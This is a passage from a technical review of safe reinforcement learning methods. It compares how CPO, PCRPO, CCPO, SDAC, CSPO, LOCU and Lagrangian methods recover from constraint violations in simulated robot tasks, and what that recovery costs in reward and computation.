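The sweep did not reach $\beta = 1$, so the closest thing to a test of ignoring reward is the comparison with CPO at a threshold of zero. On Car Circle, both methods had 99% safe episodes, but SB-TRPO earned a safe reward of 7.5 and CPO only 0.96. In videos, CPO's robot moved back and forth near the centre of the circle. On Car Goal, SB-TRPO earned 1.4 with 66% safe episodes, while CPO earned $-0.73$ with 82%.

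The angles between updates and gradients support the explanation. On Car Circle, CPO's updates were mostly at 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient, as expected if it spent much of its training in recovery, while SB-TRPO's were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees. But SB-TRPO also used 50 conjugate gradient iterations to CPO's 15, a fifth of CPO's damping, and no critic in these runs, so the gap isn't due to the recovery rule alone.

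### PCRPO: a band around the threshold

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build on CRPO. Their algorithm, PCRPO, softens the abrupt switch between repairs and reward steps with a slack band that extends from $h^-$ below the threshold to $h^+$ above it:

- If the cost is above $d + h^+$, the update lowers the cost and ignores reward.
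- If the cost is between $d + h^-$ and $d + h^+$, the update uses both gradients.
- If the cost is below $d + h^-$, the update only increases reward.

Here $h^-$ is a negative number. The paper's text mixes up the two extreme settings, an infinite $h^+$ and an infinite $h^-$, but its pseudocode has them the right way round. An experiment on a walking task with a cost limit of 40 used a band of 5 on either side. A policy with a cost of 60 would recover as under CRPO until its cost fell to 45, and only then start to consider reward.

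Inside the band, PCRPO averages the reward gradient $g$ and the cost-reducing gradient $a = -b$ if the angle between them is below 90 degrees. If they conflict, it first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g^+ = g - \frac{g^T a}{\|a\|^2}\,a, \qquad a^+ = a - \frac{a^T g}{\|g\|^2}\,g, \qquad \Delta \propto \tfrac12\left(g^+ + a^+\right).$$

For constraint 1 at the start of the running example, $g = (-1.22, 3.59)$ and $a = (1, 0)$. A full step along their plain average would raise the violation by 0.06, because the reward gradient $g$ is almost four times as long as $a$. After projection, $g^+ = (0, 3.59)$ no longer affects constraint 1, and $a^+ = (0.90, 0.30)$ still lowers it. A full step along the average of $g^+$ and $a^+$ reduces the violation by 0.22.

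This progress is slow, and its rate depends on the units of reward. If all rewards were ten times as large, the reduction would shrink to 0.02. In its experiments on the OmniSafe benchmark, PCRPO standardises the advantages, which keeps the two gradients on more comparable scales.

### What PCRPO's theorem and experiments cover

Gu and colleagues prove that each update inside the band improves performance if the gradients are exact and change at a rate of at most $L$, and the learning rate is at most $1/L$. But they define performance as reward minus cost, so it can improve while cost rises, as long as reward rises more. For very short steps, the projection guarantees that the cost falls. But at a learning rate of $1/L$, the proof's inequality no longer ensures this once the reward gradient is twice as long as the cost gradient. They also claim convergence to the best performance, which doesn't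 follow from steady improvement alone, since a neural network's policy could approach a local optimum.

The experiment closest to isolating the trade-off varied the slack band on the walking task. The researchers optimised for reward alone during the first 640,000 time steps before adding safety, so the algorithm had to repair a policy that could already walk. With a fixed band of 20 on either side of the limit, the cost settled at the boundary of the band. With a band that shrank to zero during training, the cost settled at the limit itself and the reward remained good. According to the paper, which shows the results only as curves, all the settings balanced reward and cost better than CRPO.

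On another task, a hopping robot with a cost limit of 25, the band ran from 16 to 25. PCRPO therefore did not use reward whenever the policy was in violation, as CRPO does not. Its good results on this task support caution near the threshold, but they don't show whether to keep using reward during recovery.

### CCPO: a guarantee for reward and risk separately

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* uses the same two projections as PCRPO in an algorithm called CCPO, but changes the weights:

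$$\Delta = \eta\,\frac{\|a\|\,g^+ + \|g\|\,a^+}{\|g\| + \|a\|},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The set of all positive combinations of $g^+$ and $a^+$ is the cone in the title. Every direction inside it improves both objectives to first order.

The paper shows why no fixed weight on the original gradients can do the same. In the running example, a weighted average improves both reward and constraint 1 only if reward gets between 8% and 45% of the weight. This range shifts during training as the gradients' lengths and the angle between them change, and it disappears when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

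CCPO's weights make the two projected parts equally long, so the scale of the rewards no longer affects the direction. The update then points halfway between the original gradients. Scaling both gradients to length 1 and adding them would give the same direction without any projection. A full step in this direction achieves a share $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ of both the best cost reduction and the best reward gain, which is 58% for constraint 1. Gradient integration achieves the same share for two conflicting costs, so CCPO in effect treats reward as one more constraint to repair.

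CCPO lowers a learned measure of risk between 0 and 1, not the expected cost. In the simplest version, a run whose first violation comes at step $N$ has a risk of $\gamma^N$, and a run without violations has a risk of 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a first violation at step 10 gives a risk of 0.90, and one at step 100 gives 0.37. CCPO has no threshold, so it keeps lowering the risk even when occasional violations would be acceptable.

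The main theorem says that one update both raises the return and lowers the risk if the two gradients conflict without being exactly opposed and

$$\eta < \min\left(\frac{1}{2L_r},\; \frac{1}{2L_c}\right),$$

where $L_r$ and $L_c$ limit how fast the gradients of return and risk change. This is stronger than PCRPO's result because it covers each objective separately, and the limit on $\eta$ doesn't depend on the angle or on the gradients' lengths. It still needs exact gradients. The amount of improvement also shrinks with the squared sine of the angle, which is 0.03 at 170 degrees. If the sine falls below a set minimum, CCPO drops reward and only lowers the risk.

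A further theorem bounds the number of updates until the risk is within $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$ of its minimum, after which it stays there. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a risk gradient whose size is at least proportional to the excess risk. The second assumption rules out poor local minima and flat regions, which are the main obstacles for neural networks. When the risk and reward tolerances are small, halving both can multiply the bound by 64.

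According to the paper, CCPO's signal for distinguishing good actions from bad ones weakens as a violation gets more severe, so it is most informative before the agent crosses the constraint boundary. CCPO may therefore be better at avoiding violations than at correcting a policy that starts with a severe one.

### CCPO's experiments

The clearest test of reward lost to safety is a braking task in which a car has to stop before an obstacle with as little braking effort and speed as possible. The researchers could calculate the optimum for this task. CCPO and CPO both stopped in time from all 15 initial states, but CCPO's combined score for braking effort and speed (lower is better) was on average 1.05% above the optimum, and CPO's was 39.44% above it. PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP each failed from at least one state.

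The researchers also compared CCPO with PCRPO on four robot navigation tasks, with five training runs each.

| Task | CCPO: episodes with a violation | Return | PCRPO: episodes with a violation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9% | 23.7 | 42.8% | 22.0 |
| CarGoal | 0.5% | 28.6 | 11.9% | 24.9 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3% | 25.1 | 16.8% | 8.8 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5% | 13.9 | 6.6% | 15.2 |

CCPO was safer than PCRPO on every task and got more reward on three. Since it changes both the weights and the measure of risk, the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. Testing PCRPO with CCPO's risk measure would have helped, but the paper doesn't do this. Counting episodes with any violation also favours CCPO, because a method that limits expected cost isn't designed to avoid every violation.

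### When mixing stalls recovery

Projection is least useful when the policy already earns as much reward as it can for its level of cost. Reward can then rise only if cost rises too, so the gradients for raising reward and lowering cost point in opposite directions. Both projected gradients are zero, and the policy doesn't move even if it still violates the constraint.

The running example has such a point at $(-1, 1.58)$, where constraint 1 is violated by 1 and constraint 2 holds. A pure cost step would reach the boundary in one update. SB-TRPO with $\beta = 0.75$ would cover 0.75 of the distance, and a fixed mixture with $t = 0.75$ would cover 0.5. CCPO would take the pure cost step because the gradients are opposed. PCRPO would leave the policy where it is if its band extended more than 1 above the threshold. Shrinking the band solves this, because the top of the band eventually falls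 below the policy's cost and PCRPO then stops using the reward gradient. That may be why the shrinking band brought the walking robot's cost down to its limit when the fixed one didn't.

Noise can cause a different kind of failure in methods that adapt their weights. These methods compute the weights from the same estimated gradients that they then combine, so an error in a gradient also changes its weight. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this correlation can bias the combined direction enough to prevent convergence. To reduce the noise, they train the critics longer before each update, which adds computation to every recovery step. A pure cost step avoids this bias because it doesn't use weights.

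## Which method recovers faster in experiments, and at what price?

The theory behind these methods rarely predicts how long a neural-network policy will take to recover, so this comparison relies on experiments. In them, repairing several constraints together was faster than repairing them one at a time. Among algorithms with Lagrange multipliers, those that also penalise the current violation recovered fastest. Both findings have caveats, because the algorithms differ in more than their recovery rules and the experiments measure recovery in different ways.

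### Joint repair against one-at-a-time repair

Kim and colleagues trained simulated robots to follow velocity commands, using the four-legged Mini-Cheetah and Laikago and the two-legged Cassie. Three constraints limit how often a robot tilts too far, sinks too low or puts its feet down out of rhythm. On average over the robots, with five training runs for each, the second-best method needed 1.93 times as many training steps to satisfy all three constraints as SDAC, the full algorithm that contains gradient integration. SDAC also had the highest reward and the fewest violations on every robot.

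Two of the comparison methods, CPO and OffTRC, were trust-region methods that repaired one violated constraint at a time. OffTRC extends CPO by reusing old data. Both satisfied the constraints reliably but took longer. The third method, a Lagrangian method called WCSAC, failed to satisfy the constraints and earned the least reward. The researchers attribute this to its multipliers, which change at the same time as the policy and can make training unstable.

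However, SDAC has other advantages besides joint repair. It reuses old data, unlike CPO, and its critics predict the whole distribution of future costs, unlike OffTRC's. The same paper also tests four other tasks with one constraint each, where gradient integration takes exactly the same recovery step as CPO and so can't give SDAC an advantage. SDAC still had 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best method. That figure counts violations rather than steps to feasibility, and it comes from a stricter constraint that also penalises variable costs, but it shows that SDAC's other components can make a difference of similar size.

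The paper's ablation study is therefore a cleaner test, because it changes only the recovery rule. One version of SDAC used gradient integration, and the other repaired the constraints in order from the first to the third. Gradient integration reached feasible policies faster, and its training curves were steadier. The paper shows this result only as curves, which isn't enough to credit joint repair with the whole factor of 1.93. The ablation also tests just one repair order. Order could matter when costs are curved and gradients are noisy, even though every order took the same number of updates in the running example.

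### How long a single violation lasts

Belouadah and colleagues measured recovery more directly. They trained twelve algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In five of the tasks, a robot has to move forward without going too fast. In the other four, it has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding unsafe areas. Each task has a single constraint with a threshold of 25. Every algorithm had five training runs of 10 million steps, divided into 500 epochs. The paper introduces three measures:

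- **Time to safety** is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the threshold.
- **Violation frequency** is the share of epochs in violation, counted after the first 30% of training.
- **Reward preservation** is the average reward after recovery divided by the reward before the violation.

The appendix gives detailed values for six algorithms, all of which use multipliers. One of them, APPO, adds the squared penalty of an augmented Lagrangian to PPO. CPO, PCPO and P3O are missing, so the paper has no comparable recovery times for projection or for a pure penalty. The table's means over nine tasks are simple averages of the published values.

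| | CSPO | APPO | PID Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to safety: PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 21.5 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 | 30.5 | 35.7 |
| Mean of nine tasks | 4.5 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 26.8 |
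| Number of violations: Ant | 123 | 139 | 135 | 122 | 125 | 150 |
| Mean of nine tasks | 78 | 117 | 126 | 115 | 104 | 140 |

CSPO and APPO recovered in about a third of the time PPO-Lagrangian took. Both add a penalty that acts on the violation immediately, which fits the explanation that an ordinary multiplier responds too late. PID control, which also responds immediately, was the third fastest.

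CSPO recovered faster than APPO on six tasks and slower on three, but APPO's average recovery time was slightly lower. The difference exceeded both methods' standard deviations only on PointGoal and PointButton, where CSPO was faster, and on HalfCheetah, where APPO was faster. Without its scaling by the slope of the cost, CSPO would be similar to APPO, so Belouadah and colleagues treat CSPO's better results as evidence that the scaling helps. But APPO's penalty also starts before the cost reaches the threshold, so the scaling isn't the only difference between the two methods.

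CSPO's clearer advantage is that it had a third fewer violations. The count must be of epochs in violation, because FOCOPS had 214.5 violations on PointGoal with an average time to safety of 21.5 epochs, and that many separate violations wouldn't fit into a run of 500 epochs.

Fast recovery doesn't always mean less time in violation. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian both spent about 122 epochs above the limit, although CSPO's violations were much shorter. Dividing those epochs by each method's time to safety gives roughly 24 violations for CSPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian. Most of CSPO's were probably small, chance crossings of the limit, but none of the three measures captures the size of a violation. The measures show how well an algorithm keeps a trained policy near its limit, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it recovers from a very unsafe policy.

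Differences in the multiplier learning rate may also have affected the ranking. CUP and FOCOPS used a rate of 0.01, while PPO-Lagrangian, APPO and CSPO used 0.035. The lower rate could partly explain why CUP and FOCOPS took long to recover.

Reward preservation separates the algorithms less well, because most values are within a few per cent of 1. PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper is an exception, at 0.82. Reward also usually rises during training, so longer violations tend to raise the ratio. On Ant, FOCOPS scored 1.03 with violations that lasted 24 epochs on average. The ratio also means little when rewards are close to zero or negative, as on CarButton, where the final reward was 0.70 for CSPO and $-1.36$ for PID Lagrangian. If the reward is negative both before and after a violation, a ratio below 1 means that the reward improved.

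### Slower recovery on steep costs

Belouadah and colleagues also split CSPO's violations by the length of the cost gradient, comparing the flattest 30% with the steepest 30%.

| | Time to safety, flat | Time to safety, steep | Reward preservation, flat | Reward preservation, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.63 | 5.25 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Humanoid | 2.33 | 6.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.19 | 7.45 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

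Their explanation is that CSPO moves more cautiously where the cost is steep, which avoids overshooting and preserves reward. The table supports only part of this, since recovery is slower on steep costs but slightly less reward is preserved there.

Recovery on steep costs may instead be slow because the violations were larger to begin with. The same change in the policy raises a steep cost more than a flat one, and CSPO's correction aims to remove a fixed fraction of the violation regardless of the slope. The paper doesn't compare violations of equal size or report results for steep and flat costs separately for other algorithms, so it is unclear whether slow recovery on steep costs is particular to CSPO.

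### Reward and cost at the end of training

The same paper reports final results for all twelve algorithms, including CPO and PCPO. The table shows final reward, with cost in brackets, for six of them. Each value is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the data.

| | Ant | Humanoid | Hopper | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 3,232 (24.5) | 6,497 (18.0) | 1,692 (7.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
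| APPO | 2,961 (24.5) | 6,093 (25.3) | 1,230 (23.6) | 23.1 (24.3) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 (24.3) | 6,415 (25.5) | 607 (22.6) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| PID Lagrangian | 3,190 (25.3) | 6,417 (26.4) | 1,579 (21.4) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| CPO | 3,056 (19.6) | 6,213 (18.3) | 1,639 (28.1) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| PCPO | 1,729 (18.5) | 4,706 (14.7) | 1,113 (22.5) | 19.8 (27.1) |

CSPO earned the most reward of these six on all four tasks and kept its cost within the limit. Its lead is often small, though, and doesn't extend to every task. On HalfCheetah it earned 2,008, while PID Lagrangian earned 2,798 and FOCOPS 2,871, both within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues also used one value of $\alpha$ for CSPO on walking and swimming tasks and another on navigation tasks, but they list a single set of parameters for each of the other algorithms.

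In its own paper, PCPO earned more reward than CPO with far fewer violations. Here it earned less reward than CPO on all four tasks, and just over half as much on Ant. This may be because both algorithms used a trust-region limit of 0.01 here, rather than the much smaller value that favoured PCPO in its original experiments. These are final results, so they don't show which algorithm recovers faster.

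### Several violations at once

Lim and Yoo come closest to testing recovery from a policy that violates several constraints at once. They compared LOCU with gradient integration, CRPO, PCRPO and PID Lagrangian methods, some of which also used gradient shaping. For gradient integration, they used only SDAC's policy update and kept the rest of their own setup. On the legged robots, all methods had the same type of cost critic. These choices remove much of the uncertainty about the effect of SDAC's other advantages.

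Their walking tasks use Cassie and Laikago, with the same kinds of constraint on tilt, height and foot timing as before. When a robot falls, the simulator freezes its state until the episode's time runs out, so a robot that falls after 20 of 500 steps can keep incurring the tilt cost for the other 480. Training therefore starts with severe violations of several constraints.

LOCU and gradient integration earned the highest rewards on both robots and met all three limits. PCRPO didn't converge reliably. CRPO chose one violated constraint at a time, with larger violations more likely to be chosen, and did not match the two joint methods. The comparison supports Kim and colleagues' result with more closely matched algorithms, but it covers trained policies rather than recovery times. Lim and Yoo plot learning curves but don't report how many steps each method needed to reach a feasible policy.

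The two joint methods differed on the task with six constraints, in which Cassie also had to reach goals while meeting limits on speed, energy use and contact with hazards. Gradient integration far exceeded its tilt and height limits on this task. LOCU satisfied its constraints, and did so again when the researchers added twelve looser copies of them. A standard solver given the same problem in LOCU's coordinates came closest to LOCU's results, although it violated some constraints. The change of coordinates therefore seems to matter more than the choice of solver.

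Experiments that removed parts of LOCU similarly suggest that the descent direction in its recovery rule is not enough on its own when many constraints overlap. Without Löwdin orthogonalisation, LOCU converged more slowly than a version of CPO that adds the gradients of the violated constraints. When it also no longer dropped irrelevant constraints or grouped similar ones, early training varied greatly between runs, and some runs ended with less than half of LOCU's usual reward.

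### Tight and overlapping limits

Lim and Yoo also used a version of the Circle task that has a speed limit as well as a boundary, with a ball, a car and a drone as agents. LOCU met both limits for every agent. For the ball and the drone, it had the highest reward of the methods that met both limits, and its reward for the car was competitive.

A third constraint set a minimum speed, which an agent that has not yet learned to move violates from the start. Lim and Yoo raised this minimum in one set of tests and added overlapping constraints of all three types in another. LOCU's reward fell by around 21% in both sets. The other methods lost 26% to 49% of their reward in the first set and 13% to 32% in the second, and they often also broke the limits.

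Some of LOCU's loss of reward was unavoidable because the version with nine constraints has a lower maximum speed. The agent has to keep its speed between 70% and 90% of the base limit, compared with 60% to 100% in the version with three. Reward is proportional to speed, so an agent at the maximum earns about a tenth less. At least one method lost less reward than LOCU in these tests, but a method can easily do that by ignoring a speed limit.

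With a smaller trust region, both LOCU and gradient integration needed more updates to become feasible from an infeasible start, which left fewer for improving the reward. Their final rewards fell by similar amounts as the region shrank, but their constraint costs did not get worse.

### Why the results don't form one ranking

The results of the three papers can't be combined to conclude, for example, that CSPO recovers faster than CRPO, because Belouadah and colleagues didn't test CRPO or gradient integration, and Lim and Yoo didn't test PCPO, P3O or CSPO. All the tasks in the CSPO paper have a single constraint, so they can't show what happens when repairs conflict.

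CPO is the only algorithm in all three papers, but it doesn't provide a common reference point because each paper used a different recovery rule for it. Kim and colleagues had it repair one constraint at a time. Belouadah and colleagues used its original rule for a single constraint. Lim and Yoo had it recover along the sum of the gradients of all violated constraints.

The papers also use different endpoints when they measure recovery time. A method could reach feasibility quickly from a bad start but then cross the threshold often, or get there slowly and rarely cross it again. Five training runs per task is usual in this field but leaves wide error margins. For example, CSPO's recovery time on HalfCheetah was 8.2 epochs with a standard deviation of 3.9. All the experiments used simulated robots, so they don't show how the methods would rank on other kinds of problem.

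### The work in each update

The main computation in a trust-region method is multiplying gradients by $H^{-1}$. Each gradient needs its own run of the conjugate gradient method, called a solve in the table. First-order methods such as P3O and CSPO need no solves, but they take many small gradient steps on each batch.

| Method | Gradients and solves per update | Main settings for recovery | Weakness with noisy estimates |
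|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, PCPO | one gradient and solve each for reward and cost | trust-region size, damping | PCPO's long projections magnify errors |
| CRPO with TRPO | one gradient and one solve | tolerance | may repair the wrong constraint |
| Gradient integration | one gradient and solve per constraint, plus a quadratic program | slack, trust-region size | can give weak, noisy gradients too much weight |
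| LOCU | one gradient and solve each for reward and every constraint, plus a small program | thresholds for dropping and grouping constraints, damping | varies more between runs when damping is low |
| P3O | many steps on one combined loss, no solves | penalty weight | large weights magnify errors |
| PID Lagrangian with PPO | many steps on one combined loss, no solves | three gains | reacts to random rises in cost |
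| CSPO | many steps on one combined loss, plus one cost gradient per constraint and batch | $\alpha$, multiplier learning rate | squares errors in the gradient's length |

Kim and colleagues state that the computation required for gradient integration grows with the square of the number of constraints. If this becomes a problem, they suggest using a random subset of the constraints or updating the policy less often. On the Mini-Cheetah, with three constraints, SDAC had the third-shortest training time of the four algorithms.

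The quadratic term adds relatively little computation unless there are very many constraints. It comes from comparing every gradient with every other one, and each comparison is a single inner product. A solve takes far more computation, because every iteration passes the whole batch through the network, and the number of solves grows only in proportion to the number of constraints. With nine constraints and ten iterations per solve, LOCU needs 100 iterations per update and CRPO needs 10. If one iteration took as much computation as 1,000 inner products, the comparisons would take more than the solves only above about 10,000 constraints.

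Lim and Yoo timed whole training runs. They first used ordinary Python code, which does much of the work for each constraint in sequence, and then a version that handles the constraints in parallel. The two versions use different robots, so times can be compared only within the same version.

| | Ordinary code, 2 constraints | Ordinary code, 9 constraints | Parallel code, 6 constraints | Parallel code, 15 constraints |
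|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCU | 17:08 | 25:02 | 10:19 | 10:44 |
| Gradient integration | 18:20 | 25:40 | 10:55 | 11:19 |
| CRPO | 17:23 | 22:53 | 10:18 | 10:22 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16:27 | 17:05 | 10:22 | 10:29 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17:11 | 22:28 | 15:37 | 15:45 |

With ordinary code, adding seven more constraints lengthened LOCU's training by almost eight minutes and CRPO's by five and a half. CRPO still needs only one solve per update, so most of LOCU's extra time probably didn't come from its recovery rule. TRPO-Lagrangian's training took less than a minute longer, but its code came from a different software library.

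With parallel code, joint repair took almost no extra time. Going from 6 to 15 constraints added 25 seconds to LOCU's training time and 24 seconds to gradient integration's. PPO-Lagrangian was the slowest, even though it needs no solves, because it goes through each batch in many small pieces. Its time depends on the size of those pieces, and with pieces half as large it took about 21 minutes. These results weaken the common objection, repeated by Belouadah and colleagues, that trust-region methods require too much computation.

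### Tuning can cost more than the updates

A method with fast updates can still take a long time to use if a designer has to train it many times to find settings that work. Lim and Yoo tested 30 combinations of the three PID gains on the Circle task with three constraints, using gradient shaping and five training runs per combination, for a total of 150 runs. This method took about 18 minutes per run with two constraints. At that rate, the 150 runs would take almost two days on one machine. Joint repair with ordinary code would add only a few minutes to each run.

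The method worked only in a narrow range of settings, with an integral gain of around 0.001. In the original PID experiments, it was robust with a single constraint. Lim and Yoo suggest that this robustness weakens when several multipliers act on the same policy, because correcting one cost also changes the others.

LOCU was less sensitive to its settings in the researchers' tests. The threshold for grouping similar constraints affected early recovery a little, but final rewards were nearly the same for values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. But the researchers chose these values themselves and didn't search LOCU's settings as widely as the PID gains.

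CSPO was also less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. CSPO's final rewards and costs were similar for initial values between 0.001 and 0.05, while 0.1 made the policy too cautious. On PointGoal, larger values of CSPO's own parameter, $\alpha$, brought the cost down faster but temporarily reduced the reward.

To avoid choosing $\alpha$ by hand, Belouadah and colleagues also set it to the violation divided by the threshold, capped at 1. With a threshold of 25, a cost of 35 gives an $\alpha$ of 0.4, and a cost of 26 gives 0.04. This rule controlled the cost about as well as a fixed $\alpha$ but didn't consistently earn more reward. It seems a reasonable default when there is no time for tuning.

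### Errors in the cost estimates

How an algorithm estimates its costs can matter as much as how it uses the estimates. Kim and colleagues kept SDAC's recovery rule fixed and varied a parameter that makes its critics rely more on observed costs and less on their own predictions. Raising the parameter reduces bias but increases noise. On one navigation task, higher values led to fewer violations but also lower reward.

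Lim and Yoo had a more serious problem with how SDAC originally estimated a cost's variability. It pooled predictions from all the states in a batch, so differences between states counted as uncertainty. If one state always leads to a cost of 0 and another always leads to a cost of 10, the pooled standard deviation is 5, although neither cost is uncertain. In their walking tasks, this made updates unstable and kept some runs from converging. They fixed it by calculating the standard deviation separately for each state and action before averaging.

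They also tested LOCU with noise in the agent's observations, using the Circle task with nine constraints. They compared LOCU's way of making gradients perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. Gram–Schmidt did better than LOCU's method when it took the constraints in their original order, but worse in reverse or random order. The original order happened to put the loosest constraints last, where errors did the least harm. LOCU's method gives the same result in any order, so a designer doesn't have to find a good one. At the highest noise level, every version performed much worse, and random-order Gram–Schmidt failed most clearly. The test didn't include gradient integration, CRPO or penalty methods, so it doesn't show which recovery method works best under noise.
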